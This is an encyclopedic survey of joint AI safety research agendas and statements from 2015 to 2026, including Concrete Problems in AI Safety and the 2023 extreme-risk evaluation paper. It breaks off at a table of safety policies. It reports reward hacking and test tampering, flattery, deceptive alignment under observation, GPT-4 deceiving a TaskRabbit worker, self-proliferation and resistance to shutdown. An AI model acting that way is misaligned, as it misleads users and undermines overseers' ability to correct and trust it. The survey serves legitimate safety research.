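# Joint AI Safety Research Agendas and Collective Statements by Researchers at Rival Developers

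## What joint safety statements are and how they could have an effect

Joint AI safety statements are documents in which researchers from competing AI companies, often with colleagues from universities, non-profits and government institutes, say what they think people should do about the risks of AI. They range from a single sentence with a list of signatories to dozens of pages describing research problems. Researchers have published them since 2015, and hardly any are binding.

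The most important companies here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law firm Freshfields reports in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul that year used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The label is therefore relative, and a company that stops improving its models drops off the frontier.

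AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from doing harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, distinguishes accidents, where a system fails to work as intended, from misuse, where someone attacks or co-opts it. It adds structural risks, such as mass unemployment or military conflict, which can arise even when nothing malfunctions.

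Reducing these risks takes time and money, because a developer has to test its systems, hold back a release that fails and sometimes abandon a project. Askell and colleagues expect companies in a race to spend less on this work than they would without competitors, because a company that cuts its safety work gains on its rivals and pushes them to cut theirs. Drug companies also benefit from speed, yet they do not generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues argue that this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure keep safety standards up in that industry, and that these pressures were much weaker for AI in 2019. Their argument assumes that being first is an advantage, which they concede may not be true. If it is, a researcher who wants more caution has good reason to look for allies at rival firms.

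### Four kinds of document

A research agenda lists the problems a field should work on, with reasons. A position paper argues for a view or a course of action rather than mainly reporting new results. The two overlap so much that they form a single category. For example, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) pose open research questions about reading the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem, and also ask developers to do three things, including publishing test results.

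A conference consensus report records what the participants in a meeting could agree on. The main example in AI safety is the Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025. An older precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference in biology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, scientists and government experts at Asilomar prohibited certain experiments with recombinant DNA and designed rules for doing the research safely. The institute, a non-profit, cited Asilomar to defend its March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

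Short public statements leave out detail to attract signatories. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it doesn't propose how to do this. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In a company commitment, the firm itself makes the promise. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025. They promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach to safety. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, leading companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. These promises were voluntary,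 and there was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the earlier Bletchley summit, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British AI safety institute that access.

### What a name vouches for

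Authors take credit for a text and are responsible for its argument, though not all equally. The monitorability paper has 41 authors, including two equal first authors and three senior authors, and they are unlikely to all be equally convinced of every sentence. An endorser supports a paper without having written it. The monitorability paper lists four "expert endorsers" separately from its authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. A signatory adds their name to a finished statement and usually has no say in the wording.

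A signature is weak evidence of what the signer believes. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories of its pause letter agreed with it completely. Struckman and Kupiec, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, used interviews and questionnaires to ask 37 of them about their views. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many did not have existential risk as their main worry. They shared the view that companies were developing and deploying advanced AI too fast. The signatures were therefore evidence of that shared concern, but not of support for a pause, the letter's one concrete demand.

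Most researchers who sign do so in a personal capacity, so their signatures express their own views and do not bind their employers. The monitorability paper includes a note that its authors' views are "not necessarily of their affiliated institutions". A similar note covers the personal comments on the site of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the US government from more than a thousand employees of frontier developers. The distinction between personal and company views is clear for a junior researcher but much less so for a chief executive, who can sign as a private person while still deciding what the company does. Companies can also issue their own statements, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one from OpenAI on the same subject in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

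### Why a text that binds nobody might change behaviour

One way a joint statement could have an effect is by helping people who already want to be careful. Some of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed saw the developers as caught in competition and did not blame them. They hoped the pause letter would give cautious companies something to cite. Others wanted to get regulators to act faster or to correct the public's understanding of AI. The less optimistic signatories thought the developers were too ambitious to use the letter as a way out of the competition.

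Joint statements could also have an effect by changing what each company expects its rivals to do. In a simple example with invented numbers, two developers each decide whether to keep a costly safety practice or drop it. The table gives the payoffs to one developer; the other faces the same numbers.

| | The rival keeps the practice | The rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the practice | 4 | 0 |
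| Drop it | 3 (5 in the second version) | 2 |

If a developer estimates that its rival will keep the practice with probability p, it can compare the expected values of keeping and dropping the practice itself. Keeping it is worth 4 if the rival also keeps it and 0 if the rival drops it, which averages 4p. Dropping it is worth 3 if the rival keeps it and 2 if the rival also drops it, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Keeping the practice is therefore better when 4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3.

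Both developers prefer the outcome where both keep the practice, but they can still end up both dropping it. A developer that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of keeping the practice expects a payoff of 2 from keeping it and 2.5 from dropping it, so it drops it. If its estimate rises to 75%, the expected payoffs become 3 for keeping and 2.75 for dropping, so it keeps the practice, even though the payoff for each outcome is unchanged. If a public statement raises the estimate enough, it changes what the developer does without binding it.

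The estimate also depends on what the rival believes about the developer. Suppose a developer knows that its rival favours the practice but suspects that the rival doubts the developer's resolve. The rival will then probably drop the practice out of caution, so the developer should drop it too. Common knowledge helps with this problem. A fact is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* contrasts this with mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone knows the fact. In its example, every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may not know that the others know.

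People seem to infer common knowledge from public events. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos in which two people saw the same incident, either in plain view of each other or each in hiding. They asked whether the two could justifiably hold beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. For the public incident, 89.5% of participants agreed, compared with 17.5% for the private one. The paper also cites earlier studies of a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch large prey only by working together, but each can catch small prey alone. Participants were more willing to try for the large prey after a public smoke signal than after a chain of private messages. Similarly, in *Does communication help people coordinate?*, a 2017 experiment with twenty players on a network,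 messages to everyone helped the group reach consensus, while messages to neighbours alone did not.

Publication adds common knowledge to a private conversation between two safety teams, and some organisers explicitly aim for this. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety statement says one purpose is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, gave much the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. *Contra Common Knowledge*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that an infinite ladder of beliefs never exists among real people, some of whom will have missed the announcement. The objection is probably right but matters little here, since the example requires only a probability above 2/3, not certainty.

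The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a more awkward objection. In the example, a developer that intends to drop the practice still gains if its rival keeps it, because its payoff is then 3 instead of 2. A developer would therefore promise to keep the practice whether or not it intended to, so its rival learns nothing about its intentions from the promise.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested this on students in Barcelona, who played for small sums against anonymous partners. In the version of the game with a threshold of exactly 2/3, 40% of choices were cooperative without messages, compared with 90% when one player first sent a note saying which move they intended. On this evidence, Aumann was wrong about how people behave. But in a separate treatment, where senders had to choose their move before writing the note and both players knew this, only 47% of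 choices were cooperative, which Charness could not distinguish statistically from play without messages. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages and found a smaller effect. By Charness's account of their results, 81% of messages announced the cooperative move, but only 42% of choices were cooperative, compared with 19% without messages.

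If the 3 becomes a 5, a developer that drops the practice alone does better than it would if both kept it. Dropping is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, and keeping is still worth 4p. Keeping would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1, so a developer gains by dropping the practice even if it is certain its rival will keep it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When Charness had students play one, 79% of the messages promised cooperation, but only 10% of the choices were cooperative. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, found talk somewhat more useful. Messages raised cooperation from 22% to 40% in a prisoner's dilemma and from 61% to 84% in a stag hunt. In their dilemma, seeing what the partner had done in the previous round worked as well as a message, though most choices were still defections.

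The second version needs enforcement. Suppose a regulator or a contract imposes a penalty of F on any developer that drops the practice. Keeping the practice is then the better choice when p is above 2 − F. A penalty of 1 achieves nothing. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the threshold to one half, so beliefs matter again and a public statement could change the choice. With a penalty above 2, keeping the practice is better whatever the rival does. Enforcement works only if someone can tell who has dropped the practice, which is why discussions of pacing AI development turn so quickly to verification. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to all of them at once.

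Whether a voluntary agreement can sustain a safety practice depends mostly on what the practice costs. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes this point about models that reason in human language. If other designs perform comparably for less money, each developer has a reason to switch. The larger this extra cost, which the paper calls the "monitorability tax", the harder it is for a voluntary agreement to prevent switching.

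Laboratory games are a rough guide to companies because they can understate or overstate cooperation. Companies interact repeatedly, which by the reasoning of Askell and colleagues makes cooperation easier than in a single round. But a company can also follow a practice only partly, and its rivals may not be able to tell. In the experiments, the person who sent the message also made the move, whereas a researcher who signs a joint statement in a personal capacity usually does not decide what the company does. The signature should therefore change a rival's expectations of the company less than a promise from the company would.

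### Four questions about influence

Many statements come shortly before some of what they call for, and that alone proves little. Four questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. Did the text ask for a specific act?
2. Did the act follow?
3. Was it already under way?
4. Do those who acted cite the text?

A request is specific if an outsider could check whether someone had met it. A request to publish the results of a particular test is specific, but a request to make a risk a global priority is not, because almost any conduct is compatible with it. When a request is specific, the record mostly shows whether the act followed. Partial compliance is common, though, and the testing access promised at Bletchley shows that even a company's own word does not settle the question.

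The third question is the hardest to answer. People who work at frontier developers know their employers' plans and may well recommend what their own teams have already begun. In that case, the recommendation and the action share a cause, and neither led to the other. The best check is dated evidence from before publication. Citations also help, but they can mislead. A company may cite a respected paper to justify a decision it had already made. It may also act on a text without citing it, and if the text influenced the company by changing what it expected of its rivals, there may be nothing specific to cite.

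The questions work better for statements that request something than for statements meant to influence opinion. According to its preamble, the extinction statement was partly meant to make severe concerns easier to voice. If a researcher spoke up at a meeting because of it, that would not appear in the company's published documents. Finding that kind of effect requires interviews, like those Struckman and Kupiec conducted with signatories of the pause letter.

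## The first research agendas, 2015 and 2016

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research on AI safety and came with a list of suggested topics. Thousands of people signed it, and within six months a new grant programme had awarded about $7 million. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and four colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper that set out five problems machine-learning researchers could start on straight away.

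### The Puerto Rico meeting and the letter

The letter grew out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no press attended and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, research directors from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The programme included sessions on jobs, legal liability and what would happen if machines rapidly made themselves far more intelligent. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in the last of these, called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

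The letter circulated at the conference, as a participant noted on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which helped to organise the meeting. By the end of the year, the letter had about 8,600 signatures.

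The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They didn't specify an amount of funding, a funder or a deadline, and unlike the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, they didn't ask anyone to pause development. This made the letter easy to sign. Its signatories included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years about machines smarter than humans, and Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of such warnings.

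### The priorities paper

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the research that the signatories were supporting. They drew on comments from people at the conference. Their short-term priorities begin with economics, such as forecasting which jobs machines will take over, and with law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The rest is computer science, under four headings:

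- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: how do I stop unauthorised people from manipulating it?
- Control: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

Verification means proving that if the environment meets assumptions φ, then an AI system's behaviour meets requirements ψ. Validity concerns the harm the system can still do when that proof is flawless, either because the real world doesn't match φ or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It could empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again, which would meet the requirement but not the owner's aim of a clean floor.

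The long-term priorities apply the same four headings to systems that would outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits how far one formal system can be used to establish that another of similar strength is reliable. Control becomes harder because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction. They argued that a modest investment makes sense if the probability of such powerful systems is more than negligible, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They didn't claim that these systems were near, and they vigorously denied that the agenda was anti-AI, as some people had called it.

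Russell and colleagues presented their topics as examples and did not rank them. That was reasonable for such a young field, but it meant researchers could claim that a very wide range of projects fit the agenda.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

On 15 January, ten days after the conference ended, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The institute then invited proposals for about $6 million of the money and published the priorities document with the call.

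Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied for grants. They requested $105 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, who shared $7.1 million. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, contributed $1,186,000 of the money after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

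| Recipient | Topic | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI strategy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning the values of machines with those of humans | $342,727 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting when AI systems fail | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
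| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Recognising unfamiliar situations | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The transition to an AI economy | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Human oversight of AI systems | $50,000 |

The largest grant went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for policy and technical research, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Small grants paid for much less. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from the institute and $8,700 from another source would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over.

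Three members of the conference's organising committee, Russell, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman, received grants. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final review meeting, thought the panel had consistently judged proposals on quality. It was less happy with the process, because the institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams withdrew before the second round. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Deep learning was behind much of the recent progress in AI, and several of the researchers who wrote the next agenda worked on it.

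### Five concrete problems

When the 2016 paper appeared, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. In 2015, Christiano and Steinhardt attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter, and Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of grant applications. Christiano's grant supported his work on the paper.

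Amodei and colleagues considered only accidents and sorted them by where the design process goes wrong. A designer may choose the wrong objective function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour. The designer may know the right one but be unable to check it often enough. Or the objective may be right, but the system may learn from too little experience or the wrong kind. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot.

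Negative side effects arise because an objective leaves things out. Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room and a vase is in its way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will knock it over if this saves even a little time. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures how far the room is from its original state, but a robot with that penalty would also try to stop people from changing the room. A better version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. Even this has problems, since a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop.

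"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising influence, using a mathematical measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. On that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for only one bit, the same as a light switch, because a robot can only press it or not press it. The penalty might even lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

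In reward hacking, the system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes to clean, much like the robot vacuum cleaner in the 2015 paper. One cause is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Normally, a robot that uses more bleach is doing more cleaning, but if it earns reward for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggested capping the reward, combining several rewards, or planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone. They thought a full solution would be very difficult.

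Scalable oversight is a problem when designers can recognise good work but can't practically check all of it. The cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but asking the staff about every object would take up too much of their time. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying agents that see their reward on only some attempts but have to do well on all of them. Such an agent must learn to predict the reward from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and recognise when those signs are misleading. As a first experiment, they suggested showing an agent the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task, to test whether it would learn nearly as quickly as if it saw the reward every time.

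Safe exploration matters because a system that learns by trial and error can make mistakes it can't undo. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can guard against a few known dangers, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb when it gets too close to the ground, but they probably couldn't list every danger in advance for a system running a power grid. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting systems practise in simulation, learn from human demonstrations, or explore freely only where they could recover from even the worst action.

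Distributional shift means that a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office, with just as much confidence. One remedy is importance weighting, which adjusts how much each training example counts to match the conditions of use. Suppose 10% of a speech recogniser's training recordings are noisy, and it gets 5% of words wrong on clean recordings and 30% wrong on noisy ones. Its average error rate in training is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If half the recordings are noisy when people use it, each noisy training example should count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each clean one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. The weighted error rate is 17.5%, which the developer can calculate without transcribing new recordings.

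The estimate is correct only if noisy recordings are as hard to recognise in use as they were in training. If the noise came from a fan in training but comes from traffic in use, the estimate could be badly wrong, and the untranscribed recordings would not reveal the error. Amodei and colleagues were particularly worried about such silent failures.

### Why the paper won readers

Much of the earlier debate was about superintelligence, and critics complained that it lacked precision. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a blog post announcing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Olah (2016) called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper described faults that researchers could already produce in small systems and suggested experiments for each problem, instead of arguing about whether the extreme scenarios were realistic. It also reviewed the large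 literatures on safe exploration and distributional shift, so researchers already working on those topics could see that their work counted as safety research.

MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt at a "middle way" in the dispute over superintelligent software. In an interview published by Conn (2016), Amodei said the reaction had been better than he expected, even among people who dismissed long-term risks. He noted that Etzioni had told the press, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness because they couldn't see how anyone would work on the problem. The paper gave them something they could test and publish.

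*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was also useful to people who worried about superintelligence. Amodei told them that their scenarios were largely the same problems in a much more powerful system, and that he disagreed with them about tactics. He wanted to work on problems where he could find his mistakes by experiment. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called the paper a milestone and considered its problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety.

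Some of this praise came from friends of the project. Krakovna had given detailed feedback on the paper. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it on behalf of Open Philanthropy and disclosed that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. Etzioni's approval is better evidence that the approach worked, because he was a critic of long-term concerns, though he had also signed the 2015 letter.

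### Which problems lasted

Current research is a better guide than citation counts to which of the five problems lasted, because later authors often cite the whole list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a "landmark" and goes through all five, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to explain them.

Work on scalable oversight has probably had the most practical success. One of the paper's suggestions was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions in place of a human's judgments. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained such a predictor on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Developers later used the same basic method to turn language models into chatbots. The problem is still open, because models now produce work that is too long or too difficult for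 people to check properly. The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability is largely about one form of oversight that takes little effort.

Reward hacking has become more important since 2016, when the examples came mostly from toy problems and video games. By 2025 developers were training language models to write programs that pass automated tests, and the models sometimes tampered with the tests or wrote code that worked only for the cases tested. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also warned in 2016 that a system could exploit flaws in a learned reward. For example, a chatbot that learns from human approval can earn approval by flattering people.

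Researchers still study distributional shift, though often under other names. They now ask whether a model that refuses dangerous requests in English will also refuse them in another language, or whether one that behaves well in tests will behave well in use.

Interest in general penalties for side effects has faded. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes two early follow-ups. One was a set of simple simulated worlds in which an agent had to reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. The other was inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as incomplete and had some success in avoiding side effects. Language models learn much common sense from text, so they don't need to be told that vases are valuable. An AI agent can still delete the wrong files, but developers mostly deal with this through permissions and confirmation requests.

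Safe exploration also gets less attention now, at least at frontier developers. Robotics researchers still study it, because a mistake can break the machine. Language models do most of their trial-and-error learning in isolated computer environments, where a mistake usually does little harm. The problem could return if developers let models learn while working on real systems.

### What the list left out

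Critics most often fault lists like this one for leaving out misuse and deception. Amodei and colleagues reasonably left out misuse because they had chosen to write about accidents. They named security and abuse as related problems, gave the example of a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system, and called research on these topics urgent. The 2015 priorities paper had covered more of these topics, including autonomous weapons and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Readers who took the five problems for the whole of AI safety would still have overlooked misuse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that a later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety more broadly, adding monitoring and effects on society.

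The objection about deception is stronger. The 2016 paper discusses deception only under reward hacking, not as a problem in its own right. In its examples, the robot might hide when people are around so that they can't point out new messes, and a sufficiently capable system might see through a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. The case that later worried researchers most is a model that has learned the wrong goal and behaves well in training because it knows that people are watching. Such a model would get high scores even from a perfect objective function. Its later misbehaviour would count as distributional shift, but most of the paper's remedies for distributional shift are meant for systems that fail out of ignorance, and they would do little about a system that knows exactly what has changed.

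Amodei defended working on problems that people could test at the time, which also explains this gap. No system in 2016 was capable enough for a realistic experiment on that kind of deception, so a list of problems "ready for experimentation today" was bound to give it little space. Focusing on testable problems was probably right for a first agenda, but it made the list a poor guide to which risks would matter most later.

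*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real deployments and argues that frameworks like the original paper's miss important parts of what goes wrong in practice.

### How much the two documents changed

The letter's request for more research was too general for an outsider to check. The priorities paper was more detailed but made no request of any particular person or organisation. Money followed quickly, and Musk cited the signatories as his reason for giving. His interest was older than the letter, though. CSER (2015) called him one of its advisers when it announced the gift, and he had already spoken at the conference. His statement also comes from the gift announcement, where one would expect him to praise the researchers. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, after the letter, but Howie Lempel, who reviewed the grant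 applications for it, had also been at the Puerto Rico conference. The conference may therefore have mattered as much as the letter.

The letter most likely helped turn existing interest into a public programme, and the priorities paper shaped what that programme funded. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the round would have funded the extra projects without its contribution, but thought some of the winners would have found money elsewhere.

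*Concrete Problems* made more specific requests. Anyone could check whether researchers had run the experiments it proposed, and they ran similar ones for several of the problems. Later authors often cite it. Some of the work had already started, however. DeepMind had announced work with Oxford on a "kill switch" for AI systems barely two weeks earlier, according to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*.

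The authors' careers make the paper's influence even harder to measure. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by August 2016 and was already planning follow-up papers. He and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, as Synthesis AI notes. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines. Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and joined the US government's AI safety institute, while Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. When these people and their colleagues worked on the five problems, they may have been following the paper or their own interests.

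The 2017 experiment on human preferences closely matches an item on the paper's list, and two of the paper's authors helped run it. But Christiano would probably have done similar work without the paper. The summary of his 2015 grant, in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, already proposes systems that predict what a human overseer would want without asking every time.

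## The 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks

In 2016 no AI system was capable enough for a realistic test of serious deception or hacking. By early 2023 outside researchers were running such tests on GPT-4. In May 2023 Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should make these tests routine and use the results to decide how they train, release and protect their models.

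The paper has 21 authors. Ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic, which he co-founded. The others, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had co-written the 2016 agenda, came from universities and non-profits. Jade Leung of OpenAI helped to organise a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023, one of two events that month mentioned in the acknowledgements. People at rival companies had therefore discussed the subject for at least three months before the paper came out on 24 May.

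Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or political disruption as serious as a war between states. They covered misuse and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They left out structural risks, because testing a model reveals little about how society will react to it.

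### What a model can do and what it is inclined to do

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, while alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to. A model that can write working attack code but refuses every request for it has the capability but not the inclination. Alignment evaluations also test whether a model seeks power, resists being shut down or pursues long-term goals nobody gave it.

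Capability and alignment tests need different methods. Someone testing for a capability has to get the best performance out of the model, using clever prompts or extra training, because a refusal can hide a skill that a determined user could unlock. Someone testing alignment has to find out how the model behaves across a huge range of situations, especially those where it could gain by misbehaving. A model's written statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build.

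The paper's rule of thumb is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming a malicious user or a misaligned model. Releasing such a model would require very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities:

- **Cyber-offence:** finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
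- **Deception:** making people believe falsehoods and keeping the story consistent
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing people's beliefs or getting them to act against their better judgment
- **Political strategy:** gaining and using political influence
- **Weapons acquisition:** obtaining weapons or helping to build them, including biological ones
- **Long-horizon planning:** making and adapting plans with many steps
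- **AI development:** building new AI systems or greatly speeding up the people who do
- **Situational awareness:** recognising that it is a model and whether it is in training, in a test or in use
- **Self-proliferation:** escaping its environment, earning money and running copies of itself

Tests already existed for some of these. ARC Evals, a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During the GPT-4 test, the model wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. Google DeepMind was working on a manipulation test called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

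### Cyber-offence from training to release

Suppose a developer plans to train a model that might be good at hacking. Under the process in the paper, the developer first tests earlier and smaller models to try to forecast how good the new one will be. It repeats the tests at regular intervals during training. If the results are worrying, it can look for the cause, change the training methods, settle for a smaller model, or pause. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies not to make firm promises to customers or investors about releasing a particular model on a particular date.

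The developer then decides whether to release the model and with what restrictions. It could limit the number of users, withhold tools for running code, or filter the model's answers. If a small release goes well, the developer can widen access, and it tests again before adding tools that could increase the risk. It may also need to test the model before using it internally, because a coding assistant with these skills could plant subtle bugs in the developer's own software.

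Disclosure is harder to get right. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to report worrying results to one another and to regulators, and to share their risk assessments before release. But a model that is very good at hacking is probably very good at other things too. Rivals who learn of the result may think they are falling behind and cut safety work to catch up. One compromise in the paper is to report only when a model passes a high threshold, and to withhold the details until release.

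Finally, the developer has to protect the model from thieves and disloyal staff, and prevent it from harming people. Recommended measures include isolating the model from other systems, monitoring its behaviour and being able to disable it quickly.

OpenAI took many of these steps in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated risky work from the internet and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. It announced all this on 18 August.

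The process worked, but OpenAI made some of these changes only after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI also seems to have decided for itself when it was safe to resume, whereas Shevlane and colleagues thought that a mature system could require an outside auditor or regulator to approve a risky training run.

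### Company policies and how they loosened

A frontier safety policy turns this process into published rules that link particular test results to safeguards. METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023. Governments later took it up. The table shows the status of the main policies, agreements and laws in early December 2026.

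| Document | First version | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Version 3.4, from July 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Version 2, from April 2025; revision announced in August 2026 |
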